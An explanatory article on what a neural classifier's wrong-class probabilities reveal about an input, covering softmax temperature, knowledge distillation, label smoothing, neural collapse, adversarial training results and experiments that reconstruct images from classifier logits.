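# What a classifier's wrong-class probabilities reveal about an input, and how distillation and adversarial defence use them

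## What are a classifier's wrong-class probabilities?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which give every class a probability and predict the class with the highest one. The probabilities for the other classes are the wrong-class probabilities. They are often tiny, but they follow a pattern. For example, a photo of a dog usually gets a much higher probability for "cat" than for "car". Engineers train small networks to reproduce these numbers from large ones. Attackers use them to alter an image so that the classifier gets it wrong, and some defences against such attacks reshape or hide them.

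### One photograph, from pixels to probabilities

PyTorch's *Getting started*, a documentation page for a tool that runs trained networks, shows how to send a photograph of a kitten to DenseNet-161, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The five highest probabilities are tiger cat (0.469), tabby (0.463), Egyptian cat (0.065), lynx (0.0013) and plastic bag (0.0002). The other 995 classes total about 0.0012.

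The image's pixels pass through a long stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the scores holds the penultimate features, a compressed description of the image that training has shaped to help tell the classes apart. The final layer uses these features to compute one raw score per class, called the logit. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, write the logit of class k as xᵀwₖ, where x is the list of features (plus a constant 1, which lets each class have a baseline score) and wₖ is the list of weights for class k. This product is calculated by multiplying each feature by its weight for class k and adding up the results. The scores for "tabby" and "plastic bag" therefore use the same features with different weights.

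Logits can be negative, or far larger than one, so a last function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it in this form, where zᵢ is the logit of class i and qᵢ its probability:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes makes the results add up to 1. T is the temperature, which is normally 1.

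Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the sum in this formula, leaving qᵢ/qⱼ = exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T). At a given temperature, the ratio between two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. At T = 1, a difference of 2.3 makes one class about ten times as probable as the other. For the kitten, the logits of tiger cat and tabby are only 0.013 apart. Tiger cat's logit is 5.9 above lynx's, which is still 1.7 above plastic bag's.

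### Hard labels, soft labels and temperature

Training data usually come with hard labels, which assign 1 to one class and 0 to all the others. A soft label assigns a probability to every class, and the output of a trained network can serve as one.

*Dark knowledge*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, compares the two on a picture of a dog, with four possible classes. The soft label is the average prediction of a group of networks, called an ensemble. The first two rows below come from the slides, and the other two follow from the softmax formula.

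| | cow | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at T = 1 | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| Logit, counted from car | 6.91 | 20.62 | 18.42 | 0 |
| Output at T = 5 | 0.037 | 0.580 | 0.374 | 0.009 |

(The slide has a softened row of its own, 0.05, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.005. Those values add up to 0.555, so they can only be a sketch.)

We can compute the fourth row from the second without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/5, which gives 0.063, 0.979, 0.631 and 0.016, and then dividing each result by their total, 1.689. The probabilities for cow and car are now large enough to read without counting zeros.

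The higher temperature hasn't brought out anything new about the picture. At T = 1, cow was already a thousand times as probable as car. At T = 5, it is only about four times as probable, four being roughly the fifth root of a thousand. Raising the temperature therefore increases both small probabilities but shrinks the ratio between them. The step is also reversible. Raising 0.037/0.009 to the fifth power gives about 1,170, which differs from 1,000 only because the probabilities in the table are rounded.

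A higher temperature can preserve differences between small probabilities when the output is rounded. At T = 1, the probabilities for cow and car both round to 0.000 at three decimals, and no later change of temperature can separate them. At T = 5, they remain distinct after the same rounding. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes. As T grows, all four probabilities approach 0.25, and as T falls towards zero, the output approaches a hard label for the top class.

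### How much the probabilities pin down

Add 10 to every logit in the table and the probabilities stay exactly as they were, because the same factor of e¹⁰ appears above and below the line in the softmax formula and cancels. Nothing else gets lost. Running the formula backwards gives zᵢ = T log qᵢ + c, with one unknown constant c for all the classes together. Anyone who has the full list of probabilities, to enough decimals, and knows the temperature therefore has the logits too, up to that constant. (This is why the table can count logits from car. Setting car to zero is a free choice.)

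Because the probabilities sum to 1, four classes leave three numbers free to vary, and K classes leave K − 1. Hinton and colleagues state on their slides that a hard label, which picks one of the K classes, carries at most log₂ K bits. That is 2 bits for the four animals and objects and just under 10 bits for the thousand classes in the kitten example. The soft output for the kitten has 999 free numbers, but that is an upper limit on how many are informative. Many may vary together, and some may be mostly noise, so experiments are needed to find how much they convey about a given image.

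### Scoring a prediction against a label

Training a network requires a measure of how far its output p is from a label y, and papers commonly use two closely related ones.

- Cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log pₖ, is the average surprise at outcomes drawn from y for someone who expected p.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ yₖ log(yₖ/pₖ), is the cross-entropy minus the part that comes from the label's own spread, so it is zero when p and y match.

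Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the label's entropy, which training doesn't change when the label is fixed, so minimising one minimises the other. Papers use either. For ordinary training on hard labels, Müller and colleagues use cross-entropy, while *REDistill* (2026), a paper on distillation, uses KL divergence.

With a hard label, both formulas reduce to −log of the probability of the correct class. For the dog, that is −log 0.9, or 0.105 using natural logarithms. The penalty would be the same if the network had given its remaining 0.1 to car instead of cat, because with a hard label the penalty on any single example depends only on the probability of the correct class, not on how the rest is divided.

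A soft label does penalise the difference, but only barely at T = 1 when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a second network reproduces the slide's output except that it swaps the probabilities of cow and car. The swap raises the cross-entropy against the soft label by 0.000007 at T = 1, and by 0.039 with both outputs at T = 5, more than five thousand times as much. Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature because the ratios between very small probabilities hold much of what a confident network has learned, yet have almost no influence on the cross-entropy at T = 1.

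Training one network on another's outputs in this way is called knowledge distillation. The network that supplies the soft labels is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Usually the teacher is a large network or an ensemble, and the student is small so that it takes less computation to run. The student doesn't have to be smaller, though. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teachers. Rich Caruana and his collaborators, whose 2006 work Hinton's group built on, trained the student to match the teacher's logits instead of its probabilities.

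### Where the name "dark knowledge" comes from

Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote titled "Dark Knowledge" at BayLearn, a machine-learning symposium, in 2014. In his abstract, available in BayLearn's *Keynotes*, he argued that an ensemble's knowledge lies mostly in how much likelier it finds some wrong answers than others, even when it considers all of them nearly impossible. Shown a BMW, for instance, it might put the chance of a garbage truck at one in a billion and the chance of a carrot far lower still. Hinton called this knowledge dark because it is "practically invisible in the class probabilities".

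The 2015 paper on distillation repeats the example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot, but doesn't use the name "dark knowledge". The name still spread, and within months *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) used it and credited Hinton, Vinyals and Dean with coining it for information "hidden" inside the teacher that a student can acquire.

The term covers two ideas that are easy to confuse. The BMW remark is about classes. Cars in general resemble trucks more than they resemble vegetables, which could be recorded once for the whole dataset. Hinton and colleagues also give an example about single images of handwritten digits. One 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ for "3" and 10⁻⁹ for "7", while another 2 gets the reverse. Both images have the same hard label and nearly the same top probability, but their wrong-class probabilities differ because one looks a little like a 3 and the other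 a little like a 7. Only this variation between images of the same class can reveal anything about an input beyond its class.

### Wrong by whose standard?

"Wrong class" can mean any class except the one with the highest probability (a non-maximal class) or any class except the true one (a non-target class). When the classifier's prediction is correct, the non-maximal and non-target classes are the same.

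The non-maximal and non-target probabilities differ when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the kitten in the PyTorch photo is a tabby. The top class is tiger cat, so the non-maximal probabilities include the 0.463 for tabby, the correct class. The non-target probabilities leave out tabby and include the 0.469 for tiger cat. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) separates the true class from the others, so it deals with the non-target classes. Furlanello and colleagues single out the true class in their derivation but use the teacher's top class instead in their experiments. This hardly matters on training images, since a good teacher gets nearly all of them right. Unless stated otherwise, "wrong-class probabilities" here means the non-maximal ones.

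### Inputs that someone has altered on purpose

The true class and the classifier's top class always differ on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. For images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. If a person still sees a dog but the classifier's top class is now cat, the true class has become one of the non-maximal classes. The attacker may aim for a particular wrong class or accept any of them.

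Accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show how well a network withstands attacks, so researchers also report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when a specified attack may alter each input up to a set limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its standard set of attacks may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. One ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

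Adversarial training is the best-established defence against adversarial examples. During training, an attack repeatedly generates these examples against the current network, which learns to label them correctly. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without this method. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.5% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.5% to 74.0%.

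The logit gap is the difference between the largest and second-largest logit (2.2 for the dog on the slide, 0.013 for the kitten). Seguin and colleagues found that the gaps were smaller on average in the adversarially trained network than in the other network, even though an attacker has to close the gap to change the answer. A wide gap is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network will resist attacks.

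Larger networks and more data have since greatly reduced this trade-off. In April 2026, the top model on the RobustBench list, which was adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy still fell to 73.71% under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps in 255.

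## Why does the score of a wrong class depend on the input's features?

A network computes all its logits from the same penultimate-layer features. If it has learned to recognise cats partly by their round, shining eyes, anything that activates the same feature, such as a car's headlights, also raises the score for "cat". This is a side effect that training on hard labels does little to prevent.

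### From features to scores

Each logit is xᵀwₖ, the features weighted for class k, so subtracting one logit from another gives

zᵢ − zⱼ = xᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ)

The probabilities determine only the differences between logits, so someone who has the full output and the weights can compute the feature vector's component along each direction wᵢ − wⱼ. Changing the features in a direction orthogonal to all of these does not change any probability.

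K classes leave only K − 1 numbers free to vary, so the output of a ten-class network reveals at most 9 directions in its feature space, and that of a thousand-class network at most 999. Müller and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 1,200 features in its penultimate layer, so its ten scores don't reveal at least 1,191 directions. Their translation model, by contrast, chooses among about 30,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) using only 512 features, so in principle its full output could determine all 512.

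These counts apply to features rather than pixels. The earlier layers have already discarded part of the image, and finding out how much remains requires reconstruction experiments.

### Two cars with different runners-up

Suppose a tiny network has three features and three classes, with these weights:

| | fur | wheels | round lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| cat | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| bicycle | 0 | 3 | 0 |

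A photo of a car from the front shows a lot of headlight and not much wheel, say fur 0, wheels 1, lights 2. A photo from the side gives fur 0, wheels 2, lights 1. Multiplying and adding produces the logits, and softmax at T = 1 does the rest:

| | logits (car, cat, bicycle) | car | cat | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the front | 9, 6, 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Car from the side | 9, 3, 6 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.047 |

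The network gives "car" the same probability for both images, so only the probabilities of the wrong classes distinguish them. Cat is twenty times as probable as bicycle when the car is seen from the front, and the ratio is reversed when it is seen from the side.

We can also work backwards from the probabilities to the features. The weights for car and bicycle differ only on round lights, so a third of the difference between those two logits equals the strength of the lights, which is 2 in one photo and 1 in the other. The car–cat difference is less helpful because it equals 3 × wheels − 4 × fur, which mixes two features. Three classes give only two independent logit differences, which are too few to determine all three features. For example, a car with some fur on the seats (fur 0.75, wheels 2, lights 2) gets exactly the same three probabilities as the car seen from the front.

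Training doesn't cut the link between headlights and "cat". With cross-entropy, each training step pushes a logit by an amount proportional to the gap between its probability and its label. For the car from the front, the push is 0.047 on the cat logit and 0.002 on the bicycle logit, and both approach zero as the network becomes confident. Meanwhile, the weight of 3 between round lights and "cat" helps on every photo of a cat, so training tends to preserve it.

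### Class-average profile and instance deviation

Some of what the wrong-class probabilities convey would be the same for any car. To separate that part out, Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025), in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, split the output f(x) for an image x of class j into two terms:

f(x) = μⱼ + δ(x)

The class-average profile μⱼ is the mean output over all images of class j. The instance deviation δ(x) is the output for image x minus that profile. If half the cars in a dataset look like the front view above and half like the side view, the profile for "car" is 0.950 for car, 0.025 for cat and 0.025 for bicycle. The deviation of the front view is then 0 for car, +0.022 for cat and −0.022 for bicycle.

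One could record the profile once for the whole dataset, so only the deviation can reveal that this car has prominent round lights.

Adelöw and colleagues computed both terms for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The profiles showed similarities among the animals, and also between bird and airplane, probably because both tend to appear against the sky. The deviations were visibly different from zero, so the output varied between images of the same class.

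The split works on probabilities, so a wrong class's rise from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ barely registers. Applying the same split to logits avoids this problem. Because the last layer is linear, the deviation of logit k is wₖ multiplied by the deviation of the features from their class average. If training squeezes the features of all cars towards one point, the deviations in their logits must also shrink towards zero.

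### Multi-view theory

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives the most detailed mathematical account of why these deviations should matter. Ten networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, all fit the training set perfectly and have nearly the same test accuracy, yet their averaged output is clearly more accurate than any of them. A single student trained on that average keeps part of the gain. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain why a network that can hold this better solution doesn't find it from the hard labels.

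The paper's explanation is that images usually offer several "views", or features that are each enough to identify the class. A car, for example, can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. The paper's thought experiment has two classes with two features each, v₁ and v₂ for cars and v₃ and v₄ for cats. In 80% of car images both car features appear at full strength, and in the other 20% only one does. Every car image also contains one of the cat features at a strength of 0.1, as when the headlights resemble a cat's eyes.

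Training on hard labels then goes as follows.

1. The network quickly picks up one feature per class, and chance in the starting weights decides which. That feature already classifies 90% of the training images correctly.
2. Those images now contribute almost nothing to further training.
3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the missing feature, so the network memorises them from their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy in training and 90% on new images.

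Different starting weights lead to different choices, so a modest number of networks will together cover all four features. For a car whose headlights look like cat eyes, the ensemble gives car and cat scores in proportion to (2, 0.1), while a single network that detects cats only by their other feature gives (2, 0). A student trained to reproduce the 0.1 must learn to detect the eyes, even though it already classified the car correctly, and it can then recognise a cat from its eyes alone.

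In this model, features of other classes appear in an image at random and equally often, so the class-average profile is roughly flat. Almost all the useful information is therefore in the instance deviation.

The theorems cover k classes with two features each. An image is a set of k² patches, a few of which contain features while the rest contain noise, and all features are at right angles to one another. In a fraction μ of the images, called "single-view", one of the two class features is very weak. The learner is a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. The table compares what Allen-Zhu and Li proved with what they measured using ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

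| | Proved test error | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 71.66% |
| Ensemble (ten networks in the experiment) | at most 0.001μ | 76.85% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | 73.74% |
| Student of one network with the same architecture | at most 0.26μ | 73.14% |

The figure of about half μ arises because a single network misses one of the two features of nearly every class, and so fails on half the single-view images. Training a network to match another of the same architecture is called self-distillation. Two independently trained networks together miss about a quarter of the features, which gives the 0.26μ. (That theorem needs the extra assumption that both features of a class are about equally easy to learn.)

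These results require k to be "sufficiently large", which is a strong condition. In the paper's example setting, the weak view has strength k^(−0.01), which only drops to a tenth when k reaches 10¹⁰⁰. The appendix allows other settings, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that a version with few classes and more features per class is possible. Still, the theorems show only that the mechanism can exist, not that it accounts for the results on CIFAR-100, where the ensemble's student recovered only 40% of the ensemble's gain instead of nearly all.

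In a more direct test for multiple views, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each new network only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.1% to 76.9% for single networks but only from 82.6% to 82.2% for ensembles. This is expected if the channels hold several views, each sufficient for classification, and the ensemble combines them.

*Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory by repeating self-distillation. If every student inherits its teacher's features and adds some of its own, accuracy should rise with each round. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% in the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62% in the next two. Accuracy rose in all three rounds for only two of the twelve combinations of architecture, augmentation and loss weighting.

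This is decent evidence against the theory as a full explanation of self-distillation, though weaker than it looks. Under the theory, each round would halve the share of missing features, so a first gain of 0.23 points predicts a second of about 0.12, which is close to the spread between repeated runs. The theory is also compatible with ensembles always beating their students, which Pham and colleagues count as a contradiction. An upper bound on both errors doesn't make them equal, and Allen-Zhu and Li had reported the same gap themselves.

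Pham and colleagues prefer the rival explanation that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. One result in their appendix fits this explanation poorly. On photographs of house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but reached a sharper minimum by both of their measures.

### How label smoothing removes the information

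Label smoothing changes the training labels slightly. It often improves accuracy, and some researchers have also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples. It takes a fraction α from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the correct class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. With α = 0.1 and the three classes above, the label for any car becomes 0.933 for the car class and 0.033 for each of the other two.

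Label smoothing trains the model to give every wrong class the same probability, whereas the loss with a hard label doesn't depend on how the wrong classes split the remaining probability. For the car seen from the front, smoothing pushes the cat logit down because a probability of 0.047 is too high, and the bicycle logit up because 0.002 is too low. For the car seen from the side, it does the reverse. This stops only when both photos produce the same output, so the scores no longer show which car had the bright headlights.

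Müller and colleagues described the effect geometrically. If the weight lists all have about the same length, a class's logit measures how close the features lie to its weight list wₖ, which acts as a template for the class. Label smoothing pulls each training image's features towards the template for its own class and to an equal distance from all the others. When they plotted the features of three classes at a time, networks trained on hard labels produced broad clouds, while those trained with smoothing produced tight clusters. The features learned from hard labels gave a rough measure of how much a particular poodle resembled a tench (a fish), but smoothing "virtually erased" that information.

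They also used 600 training images, half airplanes and half dogs, to estimate the mutual information between the difference of two logits and the image that produced it. This would be log 600, or 6.4, if the difference identified every image, and log 2, or 0.69, if it identified only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, more so with label smoothing, ending slightly above log 2.

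A teacher whose outputs convey nothing beyond the class should make a poor teacher, and an experiment on handwritten digits fits this expectation. A teacher trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student had a higher error of 0.91%. The two students differ by 17 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and the teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

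### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that smoothed teachers produced slightly better students (71.8% against 71.4% for a ResNet-18). In their view, it matters more to tell a toy poodle from a miniature poodle, and smoothing moves those clusters further apart. How much a poodle resembles a tench hardly matters to them, because nobody confuses the two.

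Smoothing reduced the variance of the probabilities within a class from 0.3217 to 0.3106 for a ResNet-50, about 3%, and by almost nothing for a ResNet-18. But the variance of raw probabilities mostly reflects the large ones, so smoothing could entirely erase the differences among tiny wrong-class probabilities without changing it much.

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, argued that the answer depends on the temperature. Shen and colleagues had distilled at T = 1. After smoothing, the wrong-class probability that remains sits mostly on close relatives, such as miniature and toy poodle for a standard poodle. Raising the temperature magnifies it, and the student's features for standard poodles drift towards the other poodles, which undoes the extra separation. Their accuracies on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as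 the teacher:

| Student | Temperature | Teacher trained on hard labels | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 75.4% | 75.8% |

The pattern is clear for the small student. The larger student still does better with the smoothed teacher at T = 3, so smoothed teachers don't always fail at high temperature. The account fits the digit experiment, where Müller and colleagues matched logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It fits their CIFAR-10 experiment less well, because there they used the smoothed teachers at T = 1.

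Distinguishing a class's average profile from an individual image's deviation from it resolves part of the disagreement. To show that relations between classes survive smoothing, Shen and colleagues averaged the output over all images of a class, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues did the same with 1,300 training images of standard poodles. These class-average profiles are good evidence that a smoothed network still treats standard poodles as similar to other poodles. They are not evidence either way about whether its output still carries information specific to one poodle, which is the information Müller and colleagues said it loses.

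### Neural collapse

Long training on hard labels can have much the same effect as smoothing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. With three architectures and seven datasets, they saw the penultimate features move towards a very simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse:

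- The features of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means (measured from the overall mean) become equally long and equally far apart, with the same angle between every pair.
- The weights of each class line up with its class mean.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

At full collapse, x is the mean of the image's own class and wₖ points along the mean of class k, so (with equal biases) each logit is proportional to the cosine of the angle between these two means. That cosine is 1 for the correct class and −1/(K − 1) for every other class, or −0.11 for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10. All the wrong-class probabilities are then equal, and because the image no longer deviates from its class mean, they reveal nothing specific to it. Label smoothing uses this same pattern as its training target.

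Real networks approach this limit without reaching it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until it converged. The features seemed to have collapsed, but clustering them still recovered the original ten classes. So the small variation that remains can have structure. That structure may not affect the scores, though, because with five classes the scores reflect only four directions in feature space, and the structure may lie along others.

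Collapse is also mainly a property of training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that it did not appear on CIFAR-10's test images, and that more collapse in training sometimes went with worse test performance. Müller and colleagues similarly found that, with smoothing on CIFAR-100, a class that formed a tight cluster in training spread out on validation images. A network's scores for a new photo may therefore reveal a good deal about that photo even when its scores for training photos reveal little. Distillation usually reuses the teacher's training images, so it gets the less informative scores.

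Adelöw and colleagues concluded that networks hold instance information only temporarily during training, and that any method that keeps hard labels in its loss will gradually remove it. They trained networks on a running average of the network's past predictions for each image, using the hard label only to initialise the average. On CIFAR-10, the deviations stayed large under this method but shrank to varying degrees under the earlier self-distillation methods they compared. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 78.4% accuracy, up from 76.1% with ordinary training. They acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from how the method changes optimisation.

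Language tasks are partly protected from collapse. Müller and colleagues' translation model predicted the next token correctly only about 80% of the time on its own training data, so it never entered the phase in which Papyan and colleagues observed collapse. It also couldn't have collapsed completely, because at most 513 points can be equally far apart in 512 dimensions, and the model has to place about 30,000 tokens there. Some wrong tokens must therefore lie closer to the right one than others do. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues distilled English-to-German translation models, the students of the teacher trained with label smoothing did slightly better than those of the unsmoothed teacher at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3.

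## How much of an input can be recovered from the output alone?

Researchers have rebuilt photographs from an image classifier's 1,000 scores, with the right colours and rough layout but without the fine detail. They have also recovered whole prompts word for word from a language model's next-token probabilities. In both cases they trained a second network, called a decoder or inverter, on many pairs of inputs and outputs, and tested it on the outputs for new inputs. This network also learns what photographs or prompts are usually like, so a detail in a reconstruction may be a good guess rather than information from the output.

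### The recoloured apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, built a decoder that reconstructs photographs from the output of AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The decoder passes a photograph's 1,000 logits through three fully connected layers, then enlarges the result in five steps to a colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels. They kept AlexNet fixed and trained the decoder to minimise the squared difference between its picture and the original.

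The best reconstruction under this training goal is the average of all natural images that could have produced the same logits. If nearly all of those images have a red object in the middle but its outline varies, the average has a red middle with blurred edges. The pictures reconstructed from AlexNet's logits were blurry, but they had the right colours, and large objects were roughly in place. They became far clearer when Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own weights for reconstruction, so much of the blur comes from training for classification.

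To see which scores the picture depended on, they took a photo of a red apple, changed its hue to make a green and a blue copy, and computed the logits of all three. They then gave the decoder three versions of each output:

- all 1,000 logits
- the five largest logits, with the other 995 set to zero
- the other 995 logits, with the five largest set to zero

The decoder reproduced each apple's colour accurately from the full output. The picture's quality depended little on the top five classes and mostly on the other 995. Dosovitskiy and Brox took this as support for Hinton's idea of dark knowledge, and concluded that the small probabilities carry more information than the prediction.

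The blue apple is good evidence that the output conveys colour. A decoder given only the class "apple" would have made it red or green, because hardly any photos show blue apples.

The evidence about which logits hold the information is weaker. Zeroing 995 logits is a much bigger change than zeroing five, so the 995 would yield a better picture than the five even if every logit were equally informative. Zeroing a logit also gives the class a definite score rather than removing its score. For example, if the top logit is 15, a class at zero is about three million times less probable than the top class. The decoder had been trained only on complete outputs, so a poor picture from five logits may just mean that the input differed from its training data. The comparison also rests on example pictures, not on measured errors.

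A fair control would train a separate decoder for each version of the output, with the same design and data, and compare their errors on new photos. It would also include a decoder for five randomly chosen classes, to separate the effect of keeping the top classes from the effect of keeping only five numbers. As a precedent for the retraining, *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) describes an image decoder trained specifically for truncated outputs, where someone receives only part of the prediction.

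### Handwritten digits, sampled instead of averaged

An average can hide information that the output contains. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, therefore trained a decoder that draws samples. It generates an image one pixel at a time, choosing each pixel at random from a distribution that depends on the earlier pixels and the classifier's output. Each run gives a different sharp image, and the features that stay the same across runs are the ones the output determines.

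One experiment used a classifier with 99.6% accuracy on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Samples generated from the classifier's ten logits alone matched the original digit's writing style and slant as well as its class. Style and slant are the kind of difference between one 2 and another that Hinton's group had described.

Another of their tests shows how misleading a blurred average can be. They trained a network on randomly shifted, rotated and stretched digits, and gave it a layer that ignores position. The average reconstruction from its last hidden layer was a smudge, which suggested that the network had discarded nearly everything about the image. But the individual samples showed digits in many different places with the original style and rotation, so the network had lost the position and little else that a viewer would notice.

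The sampling decoder also gives a number. If x is the image and h is the classifier's output, the mutual information between them satisfies

I(x; h) ≥ H(x) + E[log p(x | h)]

Here H(x) is the uncertainty about the image before seeing the output, and the last term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the true image. A poor decoder lowers the right-hand side, so as long as H(x) is right, this method can underestimate the information but not overestimate it. Nash and colleagues used it to compare layers, and reported only the last term because H(x) is the same for every layer.

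As a second control, one could train the decoder again with only the predicted class as input, and subtract its average log-probability from that of the decoder given the full output. H(x) cancels, and so does most of the effect of what both decoders learned about digits in general. The difference estimates how much the output reveals about an image beyond its predicted class.

### Photographs from ImageNet logits

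Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, tested whether a better decoder could recover recognisable objects from the logits of a large classifier. Their generator takes the logits and 120 random numbers and produces a 64 × 64 picture. They trained it against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real photographs from generated ones and to detect pictures that don't fit the logits.

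The results look much more like photographs than the 2015 pictures do. Colours, textures and the general background usually survive, and the object is often recognisable. The generator doesn't recover left–right orientation, exact positions, background details or the number of objects, such as hockey players or dogs. The loss of orientation and position makes sense because engineers train these classifiers on mirrored and shifted copies of each photo so that neither affects the scores.

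Reconstructions of misclassified photos looked about as good as those of correctly classified ones, so they were not simply generic images of the top class.

Teterwak and colleagues compared three classifiers: a standard ResNet-152, an adversarially trained ("robust") ResNet-152, and Inception-V3. Four people looked at 64 original images per comparison, each shown with two reconstructions, and chose the reconstruction closer to the original.

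- They preferred the robust ResNet to the standard one in 76.5% of cases, against 23.5%.
- They preferred the new generator to a decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox had published in 2016 in 87.5% of cases, with both applied to the robust ResNet.
- They preferred the standard ResNet to Inception in 52.7% of cases, which is 135 of 256 choices and well within what chance would give.

They also computed LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look, where lower means more similar:

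| Classifier | Decoder | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | New generator | 0.314 |
| Robust ResNet-152 | Decoder from 2016 | 0.309 |
| Standard ResNet-152 | New generator | 0.376 |
| Inception-V3 | New generator | 0.388 |

LPIPS scores match the human judgements about the robust classifier but are slightly better for the 2016 decoder. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's training goal, which was very similar to LPIPS. That's plausible, but it also means that "closer to the original" depends on how closeness is judged.

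The robust classifier's advantage is the most solid of these results, even with only four judges. Earlier work had found a similar advantage when searching for an image step by step using the classifier's gradients, so better gradients could have explained it. The generator doesn't use those gradients, so the difference must be in the logits. The mean distance between an image's logits and the average for its class, which measures the size of the instance deviation, was also larger in the robust network (43.78 against 42.33). But the gap is only 3%, was measured on ten classes, and isn't corrected for the overall size of the logits.

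### What the decoder adds

In a different experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that a decoder can use what it learned in training to fill in information missing from its input. They computed hand-designed image features from greyscale copies of photographs, so the features contained no colour, and trained a decoder to produce the colour originals. It often coloured the sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left some people grey and sometimes produced a wrong colour.

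A generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures will fill gaps even more convincingly. Inception's reconstructions often looked more like real photographs than the standard ResNet's, but were less faithful to the original. In one, a red T-shirt became a purple one with a different design.

Teterwak and colleagues also ran the reconstructions back through the classifier. Among images the classifier had labelled correctly, the reconstruction received the same label only 54% of the time for the robust network and 49.3% for the standard one. About half of these reconstructions therefore didn't reproduce even the top class of the output they were made from.

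The reconstructions still have some value. They combine what the decoder has learned about photographs with the scores, which narrow down which of the many plausible photographs was the input. Without a constraint to keep the image natural, a search for any image that matches the output ends in something that doesn't look like a photograph. People can also build such matching inputs on purpose.

### Logits convey more than rounded probabilities

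All these image experiments used logits. Dosovitskiy and Brox treated them as equivalent to the probabilities, which is correct except that softmax removes any constant added to all the logits.

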